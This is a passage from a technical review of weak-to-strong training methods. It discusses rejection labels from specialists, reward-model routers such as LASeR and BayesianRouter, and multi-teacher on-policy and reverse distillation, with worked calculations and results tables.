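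In the finance test, rejections added little because there were many options and the system was usually wrong. Randomly routing 496 reports among specialists in 16 industries gives about 31 true labels and 465 rejections. The system was right only about 20% of the time, so by the formula one true label is worth 71 rejections, and all 465 rejections are worth six or seven true labels. Adding the rejections to the true labels reduced the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 6.5 points. With 3,269 reports, the standard deviation using both fell to 2.6 points. On the medical abstracts, where accuracy was about 70%, adding the rejections reduced the standard deviation from 0.96 to 0.73 points.

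### Searching for better agents

Yin and colleagues also used rejections to improve AI systems. They worked with ADAS and AFlow, two programs in which a language model designs a workflow, a series of prompts and steps for answering questions. The program scores each workflow on a small set of validation questions and uses the scores to design better workflows. Scoring normally requires true labels, but Yin and colleagues used rejections instead. The search changes only the workflow, so this is not weak-to-strong training in the usual sense, and there is no PGR.

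The team tried two scores, the raw share q and the accuracy estimated from q. The table shows the resulting workflows' percent accuracy on separate test questions.

| Program and score | GPQA | MATH | Medical Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS, raw share | 47.2 | 88.1 | 61.6 |
| ADAS, estimated accuracy | 42.4 | 84.2 | 67.8 |
| AFlow, raw share | 47.2 | 86.5 | 68.5 |
| AFlow, estimated accuracy | 47.2 | 86.8 | 68.9 |

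With the better of the two scores, both programs beat seven methods designed by people, such as having several copies of a model debate the answer. On the medical abstracts, the best ADAS workflow first listed the key medical principles in a text, then used the list to classify the text.

The differences between the two scores are puzzling because the estimated accuracy rises whenever q does, so both scores rank any set of workflows in the same order. Yin and colleagues attribute the differences to the greater variance of the estimated accuracy, but the formula magnifies noise and real differences between workflows equally. ADAS's gaps of four to six points may instead reflect how the search responds to the size of the numbers, or they may be chance. If they are chance, some of the lead over the human designs could be chance too, and reporting the better of two scores adds to that lead.

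The scores were also very noisy. With one rejection for each of GPQA's 88 validation questions, the estimated accuracy of a workflow that is right 47% of the time has a standard deviation of about 12 points. Comparing workflows on the same questions removes some of this noise. Yin and colleagues compared their results only with the human designs. A search guided by true labels would have shown how much accuracy was lost by using the weaker signal, and one guided by random scores would have shown how much the rejections helped.

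### When specialists make mistakes

Real specialists will sometimes reject the correct answer, and even a few such mistakes can distort the estimate. With 800 four-option questions and a system that is right 80% of the time, about 200 questions reach the right specialist. If the specialists fail to recognize one in eight cases from their own fields, they wrongly reject 25 correct answers. Adding the 600 correct rejections gives 625 rejections, of which 4% are wrong.

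The system gives the rejected answer on about 40 of the 600 questions with a correct rejection. It also gives the rejected answer on about 20 of the other 25, where the specialists wrongly rejected the correct answer, because the system is usually right. These 60 apparent mistakes out of 625 give an estimated accuracy of 71%, which is nine points too low. Collecting more labels would not correct this. An error rate of 4% is realistic, since Wang and colleagues found that between 2.8% and 5.2% of their crowd workers' rejections were wrong, even though the workers were judging photographs of everyday things.

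The method also needs a list of answers that includes the correct one, with each answer belonging to a single field. Diagnosis fits this fairly well, but some medical questions don't. For example, whether a heart drug is safe for a patient with kidney disease depends on both fields, so neither the cardiologist nor the kidney specialist could confirm or reject an answer alone.

### What the specialists know together

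In Yin and colleagues' scheme, the specialists can answer every question as a group, even if none of them can do so alone. If each specialist can reliably judge one option, asking them in turn about the same question will reveal the answer. With four options this takes 2.25 replies on average, because three rejections leave only one possibility. At that rate, 400 replies would give about 178 true labels. For a system with 80% accuracy, the standard deviation of the accuracy estimate would be 3.0 points, almost the same as the 2.9 points from 400 randomly routed questions. True labels are also more useful for training a student.

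Another option is to send each question to the specialist who covers the answer the system gave. The share of yes replies is then the system's accuracy, and 400 replies reduce the standard deviation to 2.0 points. But the specialists would have to reply again whenever a new system gave different answers. Randomly collected labels suit an automatic search that tries many workflows, because they can be reused for any number of systems.

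Yin and colleagues compared the specialists with true labels, which are equivalent to the answers of a generalist who is never wrong, rather than with a weak generalist. A rough calculation suggests that specialists would measure accuracy much better than a weak generalist would. If a generalist is right on 60% of four-option questions and a system is right on 80%, the two will agree on only about 51%, as long as their mistakes are independent. Treating the generalist's answers as true would therefore underestimate the system's accuracy by 29 points, compared with nine points for the imperfect specialists. The generalist would have to be right about 88% of the time to do as well, which is unlikely on questions that no single expert can answer.

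## Choosing a reward model for each training example

When companies train AI assistants on comparisons between responses, the teacher is usually a reward model, a model that predicts which responses people would prefer. Different reward models are good at judging different kinds of response, so they are specialists of a sort. At least two teams have built routers that choose among them during training. The newer router learns from labeled comparisons before the student's training begins.

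### Reward models and preference pairs

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a score. It learns from preference pairs, in which a person or another model has marked one of two responses as better. The standard formula, as given by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, turns the scores r₁ and r₂ into the probability that the first response is better:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

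A lead of two points, for example, means a probability of 88%.

The trained reward model can then label new pairs of responses. The student generates several responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the better of two, and the student trains on that choice. Both routers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the student's probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against an earlier copy of the student.

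Judging a story takes different skills from judging a proof, and reward models learn from different collections of preferences, so each is better at some subjects than others. On *RM-Bench* (2024), a test of reward models, Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model scored 71.2% on chat and 59.8% on mathematics, while the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model scored 61.7% on chat and 71.4% on mathematics. Each model can still label any pair and is usually right even on its weaker subjects, so these models are not strict specialists. The choice of model for each pair therefore makes less difference to label accuracy than it did on ImageNet.

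A reward model's accuracy doesn't fully determine how well a student trained with it performs. Malik and colleagues found that students can do much worse when they and the reward model come from different families of base models, even if the reward model scores higher on the benchmark.

### Learning by trial

When the best reward model isn't known in advance, a router can try the candidates and track the results. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record so far may never return to a good one that paid out little at first.

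Thompson sampling is one solution. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) dates it to 1933, when it was meant for dividing patients between two treatments in clinical trials. Suppose that reward model A has succeeded in 60 of 100 tries and reward model B in two of five. For each model, the method randomly draws a success rate that is plausible given that model's record, then picks the model with the higher draw. A's draws nearly all fall between 0.5 and 0.7, while B's range from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the method picks B about 19% of the time. If B then succeeds in eight of its next ten tries, the method will pick it about two-thirds of the time. If B fails in all ten, the method will almost never pick it again.

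### LASeR, the earlier router

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) uses a different bandit method, LinUCB. It scores a reward model by the negative of the student's training loss on a batch of 16 prompts labeled by that model, so it needs no true labels. To choose a model for the next batch, LinUCB predicts each model's score from a numerical summary of the prompts and adds a bonus for models it has rarely tried on similar prompts. The model with the highest total labels the whole batch.

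The student was Llama 3 8B, and the four reward models had about 7 billion parameters each. On three reasoning benchmarks, LASeR's students averaged 76.3% accuracy, compared with 75.1% for the best single reward model, 74.7% for random choice and 73.7% for averaging all four models' scores. Selecting the pairs on which the four models agreed most gave 75.4%. In five repeated runs, LASeR's scores on each benchmark had a standard deviation below 0.3 points, so its lead is probably not due to chance.

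The bandit also learned some of the reward models' specialities. On prompts from chatbot users, it chose the Qwen reward model about half the time for mathematics but chose two others more often for creative writing, which matches the models' strengths on a public leaderboard. However, Nguyen and colleagues had grouped these prompts into single-category batches, which made the routing easier.

It is less clear why a low training loss should indicate a good teacher. Nguyen and colleagues tried a version whose payoff used the true answers, measuring how much more often the chosen responses were correct than the rejected ones. If the ordinary payoff worked by finding accurate reward models, this version should have done at least as well, but it averaged 73.9%, less than choosing reward models at random. One possible reason is that the payoff is zero for any pair in which both responses are right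 or both are wrong, so many pairs give no information about the reward model.

### BayesianRouter's two stages

*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) introduces BayesianRouter, which chooses a reward model for each preference pair instead of each batch. The router first learns from labeled pairs which reward models are reliable, then adjusts its choices while the student trains.

For the first stage, the offline router, Wu and Lu collected 50,402 pairs with known preferences from RM-Bench and a larger dataset called HelpSteer3. They ran all four of their reward models on every pair and recorded which ones chose the better response. A small language model with 135 million parameters then learned to predict these results:

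1. It reads the prompt with each response and turns the pair into a list of numbers, h. The calculation gives the same h if the two responses switch places, so h describes the kind of comparison and not which response came first.
2. Each reward model has its own list of weights, w. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives that model's score for the pair.
3. Whenever one reward model was right about a pair and another was wrong, training raises the first one's score relative to the second's.

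A second training task, predicting separately whether each reward model is right, also makes use of the pairs on which all the models agreed.

The online stage starts from the weights learned offline but treats them as uncertain. For each new pair, it draws a plausible set of weights for each reward model and picks the model that scores highest with them. This is Thompson sampling with a success rate that depends on the pair. The chosen model labels the pair, the student trains on the label, and the router updates its estimate for that model only. Wu and Lu also tried keeping separate offline and online routers and averaging their scores, which worked less well.

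### What counts as success

As in LASeR, the reward in the online stage is the negative of the student's loss, here the DPO loss on the pair as labeled by the chosen reward model. The router compares this loss with the batch average and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The online stage does not check whether the label was correct.

With Wu and Lu's settings, the loss on a pair is

loss = log(1 + 1/R)

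where R is the factor by which training has so far changed the student's odds of giving the chosen response rather than the rejected one. Suppose training has tripled the odds of response 1 relative to response 2. A reward model that prefers response 1 then causes a loss of log(1 + 1/3), or 0.29. One that prefers response 2 causes a loss of log(1 + 3), or 1.39. The first model gets the higher reward, whichever response is really better.

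This signal depends on the reward models being chosen, because the chosen model supplies the label that determines the loss, and the student has been trained on labels from earlier choices. Before training, R is 1 for every pair and both labels give the same loss. R changes only as the student learns from the reward models, so a low loss means that a label fits what the student learned from earlier labels. The reward is therefore a form of agreement between teacher and student, and it can favor a reward model because it shares the others' mistakes.

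In the final version of their paper, presented at ICLR in 2026, Wu and Lu acknowledge that the reward may favor models that agree with a flawed student. They give two reasons for using it anyway. The first is that Thompson sampling keeps trying other reward models, whose labels move the student away from the flaw and so raise the flawed model's loss. But this works only if most of the others don't share the flaw. The second is that good reward models are consistent, which makes their labels easier to learn and keeps the loss low. But a reward model can be consistent without being accurate, for example if it always prefers the longer response.

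### Results against single models, ensembles and other routers

The student was a Llama 3 model that could already follow instructions. The reward models were a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and a Mistral-based model whose size Wu and Lu do not state.

The first three columns of results in the table give the percentage of chat prompts on which a judge preferred the trained student's response to the original student's. The next two give accuracy on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and on questions from many academic subjects (MMLU). The last column shows how often each method's label was correct in a separate simulation on pairs with known preferences.

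| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 67.6 | 54.3 | – |
| Random reward model | 58.4 | 52.5 | 61.2 | 73.5 | 56.1 | 84.5 |
| Best single reward model in each column | 61.9 | 56.3 | 64.8 | 74.5 | 57.0 | 87.7 |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.8 | 53.8 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 56.7 | 85.6 |
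| Vote, with disputed pairs counting less | 61.7 | 56.3 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 56.4 | 85.6 |
| LASeR | 60.5 | 51.3 | 62.4 | 74.0 | 56.4 | 85.5 |
| BayesianRouter, online stage only | 61.0 | 53.8 | 63.2 | 74.4 | 56.6 | 85.7 |
| BayesianRouter, offline stage only | 61.6 | 57.5 | 64.4 | 74.7 | 56.9 | 87.9 |
| BayesianRouter, both stages | 63.2 | 58.8 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 57.4 | 88.2 |

The full router had the highest score on every benchmark. It also runs only one reward model per pair, while the voting methods run all four. Its lead over the best single reward model is useful in practice because nobody knows in advance which single model will be best.

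But the lead is small, at two of the 80 prompts on MT-Bench and 15 of the 1,319 questions on GSM8K. Wu and Lu do not report how much these results vary between runs, and the three chat scores come from the same trained student, so they are not independent evidence. The router was about as good as the best single model with only the offline stage, and worse on all five benchmarks with only the online stage.

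LASeR also did worse than the best single reward model on all five, although it had beaten each individual reward model in its own team's tests. Wu and Lu found that LinUCB often settled on one reward model after a few batches. They used different reward models and a shorter training run than LASeR's team, so the two results don't directly contradict.

### How well the router picks

The simulation used 2,939 pairs from RewardBench 2, chosen so that at least one of the four reward models was right about each. An oracle that always picked a correct model would therefore score 100%. The full router labeled 88.2% correctly, 17 pairs more than the best single reward model, and that difference could easily be chance.

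This is partly because the reward models are not very specialized. Wu and Lu report each model's accuracy in five domains, and their percentages imply the number of pairs in each. Using the most accurate reward model for each domain would have labeled about 89.6% of pairs correctly, less than two percentage points more than the best single model, so no routing by domain could have gained much with these teachers.

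The offline router did far better on new pairs from HelpSteer3, one of its training datasets. It labeled 90.3% correctly, compared with 81.4% for the best single reward model and 83.2% for a majority vote. This closed nearly half the gap between the best single model and the oracle. Almost all of that advantage disappeared on RewardBench 2, which has different kinds of prompts. On mathematics pairs, the Qwen model scored 90.1%, but the router chose other models often enough to score only 86.8%. On checking whether a response obeyed a precise instruction, the router scored 65.6%, slightly below choosing a model at random and more than five points below the best model. This fits the earlier argument that reliable routing needs clean labels in every domain.

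Learning from the student's loss did little to make up for the missing labels. It added nine correct labels to the offline router's total, and the online stage on its own beat random choice by just over one point. Even that version probably benefited from labels, because Wu and Lu credit the encoder's offline training for making a simple online router sufficient.

A different online reward raised the online stage's accuracy from 85.7% to 87.7%, level with the best single reward model. All four reward models label each pair, and the chosen one gets a reward of 1 if its loss is no higher than the average of the four, and 0 otherwise. Because there are only two possible labels, the chosen model gets a 1 exactly when all four agree or when its label matches the direction in which training has moved the student. The result suggests that agreement with the student can be informative when most teachers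 are right most of the time, as these were. But this variant uses more compute, because it runs all four reward models on each pair instead of one.

### Weak teachers and a large supply of labels

Three of the four reward models were probably much smaller than the student, since Llama 3 came in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They were not necessarily weaker judges, because a small model trained on many preferences may compare responses better than a large model trained mainly to write them. Wu and Lu did not test the student as a judge. In LASeR, the teachers and the student were nearly the same size. Neither team trained a student on true preference labels, which would have provided the ceiling needed to calculate PGR. The experiments show that routing can improve training with reward models, but they do not measure weak-to-strong generalization.

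BayesianRouter also depends on correct answers, which co-supervised learning and RAVEN do without. Like the classical gate, it learned to route from supplied answers, 50,402 in this case. The amount seems to matter. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on about 2,400 labeled pairs to choose a reward model from the prompt alone, and students trained with the models it chose did no better than students trained with randomly chosen ones.

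With so many labels, Wu and Lu could instead have trained one of the reward models further or trained the student directly. None of the competing methods in their tests received these labels, so part of the router's advantage may come from the extra data rather than from routing. A reward model fine-tuned on HelpSteer3 might have matched the router's 90.3% on that dataset without the other three.

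Routing can also determine when to supplement a reward model with a stronger judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain* (Xu et al., 2025) uses a fast reward model to label the pairs it is confident about and sends the rest to a stronger but more expensive language model. At equal cost, this labeled pairs more accurately than sending randomly chosen pairs to the stronger model. However, the method requires a judge better than the reward model, and there may be no such judge when the student is more capable than all its supervisors.

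## Four small specialists training one larger language model

A specialist that is a language model can give much more detailed feedback than a reward model's single score, because it can estimate how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is at every point in the student's answer. On-policy distillation trains the student on this feedback. Several developers use this method to combine separately trained specialists into one model, and in 2026 at least two teams tried distilling from specialists half the size of the student.

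### Feedback on every token

In ordinary distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to reproduce them. The student sees only the teacher's text, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores it. The score for each token is

A = log p_T − log p_S

where p_T is the probability that the teacher gives to the token after the same preceding text, and p_S is the student's. If the teacher gives a token 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, A is 0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, A is −1.39 and training makes it less likely. The student has nothing left to learn once the two models' probabilities are equal everywhere.

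The multi-teacher form adds routing, in which a label on each training prompt, such as "mathematics" or "coding", determines which specialist scores the student's answer. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Xiaomi does this. The company first trains a general model. It then trains several copies of that model, each in a different domain, using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. Another copy of the general model becomes the student and learns from all the specialists.

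The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) confirms that Xiaomi used the method for that model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describe similar pipelines, with twelve specialists in Solar Open 2's case. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, by Park, Bae and colleagues, also lists GLM-5 as trained with on-policy distillation and Kimi K3 as trained with the multi-teacher form.

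The teachers in these pipelines are generally at least as strong as the student. Xiaomi's are the same size as the student and better in their own domains. On a mathematics competition, for example, the MiMo student started at 89.3%, its teacher scored 93.9%, and the trained student reached 94.1%. Ma and colleagues use a scale where 0 is the student's starting score and 1 means matching the specialist, whereas matching the teacher gives a PGR of 0.

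### Why imitation stops near the teacher's level

Training a student to match a weaker teacher makes the student worse wherever it is already better than the teacher, though matching is a sensible goal when the teacher is stronger. Suppose the student gives the correct next step of a proof a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.4. Then A is log(0.4 / 0.8), or −0.69, and training makes the correct step less likely.

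Students in the original weak-to-strong experiments beat their teachers by not copying all of the teachers' mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student has less chance to avoid those mistakes, because it receives the teacher's probabilities at every token and a larger model can probably represent nearly everything a smaller one does. In Li and Cai's terms, the student would inherit almost all of the teacher's error.

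The experiments fit this explanation. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, two specialists with 4 billion parameters each, one in mathematics and one in coding, taught a student with 8 billion. Plain distillation brought the student to 46.5% in mathematics and 59.5% in coding, each about two points below the specialist for that subject. Park and colleagues found that even the student's writing style came to resemble the teacher's. They compared 101 features of the student's writing, such as punctuation and the frequency of connecting words, with those of the small teacher and of an 8-billion-parameter model trained without a teacher. In all five categories of features, the student was closer to the larger model after 30 updates but closer to the small teacher after 150.

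A specialist's probabilities reflect what it learned in its domain, along with patterns from earlier training and the limits of its small size. Only the domain learning is worth passing on to the student, and comparing the specialist with a copy saved before its reinforcement learning isolates it. For example, if reinforcement learning raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, its log probability rose by log 3, or about 1.1. The student can use this change even if it would never assign the same probabilities.

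*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* adds these changes to the token scores of the student's original version and trains the student to match the result. With the same two specialists, the student reached 52.1% in mathematics, 3.3 points above the mathematics specialist, and 61.1% in coding, just below the coding specialist's 61.5%. But the student's target still contains only the improvements that the small specialists made.

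### Amplifying part of the student's own update

On-policy reverse distillation, the method that Park and colleagues propose, removes the target. The student learns from a program that checks its answers, and the specialist affects only how strongly each update moves the student in one particular direction. The method works as follows:

1. The student writes eight answers to a problem and the program checks each one. Answers that score above the average of the eight count in favor of the tokens they contain, and answers below it count against them.
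2. For each token, this gives a gradient g, a list of changes to the student's scores for every possible next token.
3. The specialist and its earlier copy read the same text. The differences between their scores for each possible next token show how the specialist's training changed its preferences. The method subtracts the average difference and rescales the list to length 1, which gives a direction d.
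4. The method measures how much of g lies along d and amplifies that part. The rest of g stays the same.

In symbols, the new update is

g′ = g + λ(d · g)d

where d · g is the sum of the products of matching entries, and λ sets the amount of amplification. It is usually 0.5, so the part of g along d becomes one and a half times as large.

This example uses lists with two entries, though real lists have one for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the specialist's direction d is (0.6, 0.8) and the student's gradient g is (2, 1). Then d · g = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The part of g along d is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and the remaining part is (0.8, −0.6). Adding half of the first part to g gives (2.6, 1.8). The student moves further in the direction the specialist took because the checked answers already supported moving that way.

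Now suppose that g is (1, −2), so d · g is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. The checked answers support moving against the specialist's direction. The method adds half of −1 × (0.6, 0.8) to g, which gives (0.7, −2.4), so the student moves away from the specialist faster than it would without the specialist's input. A method that pulled the student toward the specialist would have weakened this update.

If g is zero, g′ is zero too, so Park and colleagues conclude that the specialist can speed up learning without changing where learning stops. Their proof covers the scores for the next token but not the network's weights, where changes for different tokens can cancel out.

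Moving against the specialist is risky early in training, when the student's answers are poor and even a correct answer can contain many bad steps. The method therefore raises λ gradually from zero for updates that oppose the specialist, over the first 75 updates in the puzzle experiments. When Park and colleagues amplified only these opposing updates, accuracy soon fell almost to zero. When they amplified only the updates that agreed with the specialist, accuracy rose quickly but then declined as the answers grew longer.

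The specialist doesn't have to be very good. In a test with one teacher, a specialist that solved only 29% of its puzzles helped its student reach about 88%.

### The test with four specialists

The main experiment with several teachers used four kinds of puzzle. In Knights and Knaves, the model works out which characters are lying. In Quantum Lock, it looks for a short sequence of moves that opens a lock. In String Manipulation, it transforms a string according to given rules, and in Countdown, it combines given numbers to reach a target.

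Park and colleagues trained one specialist per puzzle, each starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. The student was the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B-Base. Each batch contained equal numbers of the four puzzles, and the matching specialist supplied the direction for each puzzle. The student's training lasted 300 updates.

The table gives the percentage score on 200 test puzzles of each kind. A Quantum Lock solution that works but is longer than necessary gets half credit. The specialists and the untrained student have one score each. The trained students' scores are averages over five checkpoints, from update 60 to update 300.

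| Model or method | Knights and Knaves | Quantum Lock | String Manipulation | Countdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, each on its own puzzle | 57.50 | 46.58 | 32.00 | 42.50 | 44.65 |
| Student before training | 11.00 | 3.14 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.04 |
| Joint reinforcement learning, no teachers | 64.90 | 43.91 | 35.90 | 46.00 | 47.68 |
| Plain multi-teacher distillation | 57.10 | 37.70 | 35.50 | 42.10 | 43.10 |
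| Reinforcement learning plus plain distillation | 65.90 | 44.09 | 35.00 | 44.90 | 47.47 |
| Reverse distillation | 80.70 | 59.68 | 39.70 | 55.00 | 58.77 |

Reverse distillation averaged 11.09 points more than joint reinforcement learning and 14.12 points more than the specialists. Its student beat each specialist on that specialist's own puzzle, and reached the specialists' average with 55% fewer updates than joint reinforcement learning. Faster learning raises an average taken over checkpoints, so the 11-point lead does not measure the gap between the two students at the end of training.

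With plain distillation, the student improved quickly, then levelled off near the specialists' average. On Quantum Lock it stayed almost nine points below the specialist. Park and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the four tasks interfered with one another, but the evidence is thin. A separate student that learned only from the Quantum Lock specialist averaged 39.62%, barely two points more than the joint student. The specialist's score of 46.58% was also probably lucky, because it came from one answer per puzzle. When the team repeatedly sampled from eight answers per puzzle, the specialist averaged 41.64%.

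Each method was trained only once. The 11-point lead is too large to be explained by the choice of test puzzles, but it is unknown how much the lead would vary if the training were repeated. The method can also amplify side effects of the specialist's training. On a different puzzle, one specialist had learned to write much shorter answers, and its student also learned to do this and stalled at 52.5%. Replacing the specialist's "before" copy with one saved after its answers had shortened raised the student to 89.5%.

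### How much the correct rewards contributed

The student learned from a program that graded each answer correctly. The program graded eight answers to each of 64 puzzles per update, or 153,600 answers over the 300 updates. Li and Cai's examples used hundreds of clean labels at most, except where the labels were meant to train the student directly.

Joint reinforcement learning beat the specialists' average with these rewards alone, without any help from the specialists. Adding the specialists made learning from correct rewards faster and better. That is useful for training models on mathematics or code, where programs can often check answers, but not for supervising work that nobody can check.

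PGR has no clear meaning here either, because the student that had only correct rewards would normally set the ceiling, and the student that also had specialists scored far above it.

The two-specialist experiment in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* is closer to the original problem because the student received no rewards for correct answers, although the specialists had learned from such rewards. Park and colleagues also tested that paper's method, using one specialist at a time on a set of competition mathematics problems and two of the puzzles. It averaged 49.22%, compared with 44.00% for the specialists and 60.81% for reverse distillation. So a student can improve on small specialists without being rewarded for correct answers, but in these tests the gain was about a third as large as with reverse distillation.

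In both multi-teacher experiments, "weak" means smaller than the student. The four puzzle specialists scored nearly nine times as high as the untrained student, and in the two-specialist experiment, the mathematics specialist scored 48.8% against the student's initial 17.0%. These students had a lot to learn from their teachers, whereas a superhuman model might start far ahead of its human supervisors.

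There is some evidence for that harder case, though none of it involves choosing among several specialists. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* also took the difference between two general models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, both worse than the student. Adding this difference raised the student's score from 17.0% to 23.0% in mathematics and from 57.6% to 58.8% in coding. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that changes learned by a small model can be passed on to students that already outperform it. In Park and colleagues' tests, however, that method averaged 37.81%, below the teachers.

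Both multi-teacher experiments used oracle routing, which picks the teacher using each question's true domain, so neither tested a routing rule. The true domain is easy to identify when the questions come from four puzzles in different formats, but a question that spans two fields would be harder to label.

Reverse distillation might tolerate a wrong label better than the other methods. If a Countdown problem went to the Knights and Knaves specialist, it would amplify an unhelpful part of the update but couldn't reverse the update, because the amplified part always keeps its sign. Under plain distillation, the student would learn to imitate a teacher that never trained on the problem. Park and colleagues did not test either method with wrong labels.

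### The missing generalist

Park and colleagues also did not compare the four specialists with a single 4-billion-parameter teacher trained on all four puzzles. Only the large student learned all four without specialists.

Their results hint at how such a generalist might have performed. Besides the joint students, they trained separate 8-billion-parameter students on each puzzle. The table compares the averages over the four puzzles.

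| Method | Four separate students | One joint student |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.81 | 47.68 |
| Plain distillation | 42.83 | 43.10 |
| Reverse distillation | 55.18 | 58.77 |

The joint students did better even though, by each checkpoint, they had practiced on only half as many puzzles of each kind. But they had made twice as many updates by then, which may explain some of the difference. If mixing the puzzles had helped a 4-billion-parameter model as much as it helped the student, a generalist teacher might have matched or beaten the four specialists. But learning four skills at once might be harder for a smaller model.

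Ma and colleagues made nearly the right comparison, using larger models. They trained one specialist each in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They also trained a generalist from the same starting model, with reinforcement learning on all three domains. The specialists beat the generalist on four of five benchmarks, but by at most 3.4 points, and trailed it by 0.1 on the fifth. A lead this small leaves little to gain from routing. Ma and colleagues did not use the generalist as a teacher, so they did not test whether the difference would carry over to a student.

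*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares one teacher with several, though the single teacher was a specialist. The researchers trained specialists in mathematics, coding and following instructions at three model sizes, with students the same size as their teachers. The table shows the students' average scores on six benchmarks.

| Model size | Best single specialist as teacher | All three specialists | All three, with feedback rescaled |
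|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 58.5 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| 4 billion | 50.9 | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| 2 billion | 28.8 | 26.6 | 29.0 |

Even when every prompt went to the right specialist, three teachers did no better than the best single teacher, which was the coding specialist at each model size. This seems to be because some specialists' feedback was much stronger than others'. Scores from the instruction-following specialist varied far more than those from the mathematics specialist at every size. In the 4-billion-parameter student, instruction following supplied 94% of the combined gradient at the start of training, and the student learned little mathematics.

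Li and colleagues corrected this by measuring how widely the token scores vary in each domain and adjusting the strength of that domain's feedback accordingly. The three specialists together then beat the best single specialist at every size, but some of the leads were small enough to be due to chance. Reverse distillation avoids part of the problem because it rescales every specialist's direction to length 1, so a specialist whose preferences changed a lot has no more influence than one whose preferences changed little.

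Training on the specialists' written answers gave higher averages than any on-policy method in the same study, with 62.6 at the largest size, 55.9 at the middle one and 32.9 at the smallest. Those runs used longer answers and a different amount of computing, so they don't show which approach is better, only that specialists can sometimes be combined without detailed feedback on the student's own text.

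### Eight skills without a checker

*Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities* (Zhou, Shen and Cheng, 2025) is an older study that uses ordinary labels, and it is the nearest test under the original weak-to-strong conditions. It uses eight datasets that test skills such as arithmetic, planning, science and reasoning about time. As in the procedure of Burns and colleagues, a small model labeled examples of each skill. One larger model then trained on the labels for all eight datasets, with no program to correct the labels.

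The models came from the Qwen-1.5 family. In the first experiments, a model with 0.5 billion parameters taught one with 1.8 billion, a 1.8-billion model taught one with 4 billion, and a 4-billion model taught one with 7 billion. The students beat their teachers on average. One student that learned all eight skills did about as well as separate students that learned one skill each, as in the puzzle experiments. Because this comparison varied the number of students but not the number of teachers, it doesn't show whether a small generalist would have produced worse labels than the small specialists.

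Plain training on the smallest teacher's labels gave a PGR of about 30%. Zhou and colleagues raised it to about 50% by selecting labels with a reward model. They trained the student on all of the teacher's labels and had it label the same examples again. They then trained the reward model to accept labels on which teacher and student agreed and to reject the student's labels where they disagreed. Finally, they used the reward model to filter all of the teacher's labels and trained the student again on the accepted ones.

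Unlike the filters in co-supervised learning, the reward model can accept a label to which the student assigns low probability. Among disputed examples, it kept a relatively high share of those that only the teacher labeled correctly. A second student trained on the first student's labels did worse than the first, so the student's own labels could not replace the teachers'.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether bad supervision in one skill harms the others. In one run they replaced the arithmetic labels with labels from a smaller model, and in another they removed arithmetic from the training data. They did the same with two reasoning skills. In each case, the student's performance on the remaining skills hardly changed.

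If this independence holds more widely, replacing a poor specialist would improve results in its domain without affecting the others. A mixed team would also be possible, with a generalist labeling the domains where it is more accurate and specialists labeling the rest.

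## Choosing a teacher for each token instead of each prompt

In multi-teacher distillation, one specialist usually scores the student's whole answer, but an answer can need several skills. For example, solving an equation, checking the result in Python and returning it in a fixed format requires mathematics, coding and instruction following at different points. Two methods published in autumn 2026 let the teacher change from token to token. In all the experiments compared in this section, the teachers are at least as large as the student, so the results are evidence about choosing among teachers, not about weak supervision.

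### Three ways to score a teacher

*MOPD-Router* (2026) uses three teachers, one each for mathematics, code and instruction following, all trained with reinforcement learning from the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B. The student has either 4 billion or 1.7 billion parameters. Each teacher gives each token the usual score, log pᵢ − log p_S, and the student trains on the weighted sum of the three scores. The team compared three rules for setting the weights.

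The first rule favors confident teachers, meaning those whose probability is concentrated on a few possible next tokens.

The second favors teachers that disagree with the student. It uses only the tokens that both the student and the teacher rank among their 16 most likely. A teacher scores highly if its probabilities for these tokens differ widely from the student's, as long as both models put most of their probability on them. This condition lowers the score of a teacher whose predictions the student could hardly follow.

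The third rule, ExpertAlign, asks whether a teacher's correction reflects its specialist training. It makes two lists over the student's 16 most likely tokens:

- e, the teacher's log probabilities minus those of the model it started from
- d, the teacher's log probabilities minus the student's

The first list shows what the teacher learned as a specialist, and the second shows how it would change the student. The rule then measures how well their directions match:

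c = (e · d) / (‖e‖ ‖d‖)

Teachers with a c of zero or less get no weight, and the others share the weight in proportion to c.

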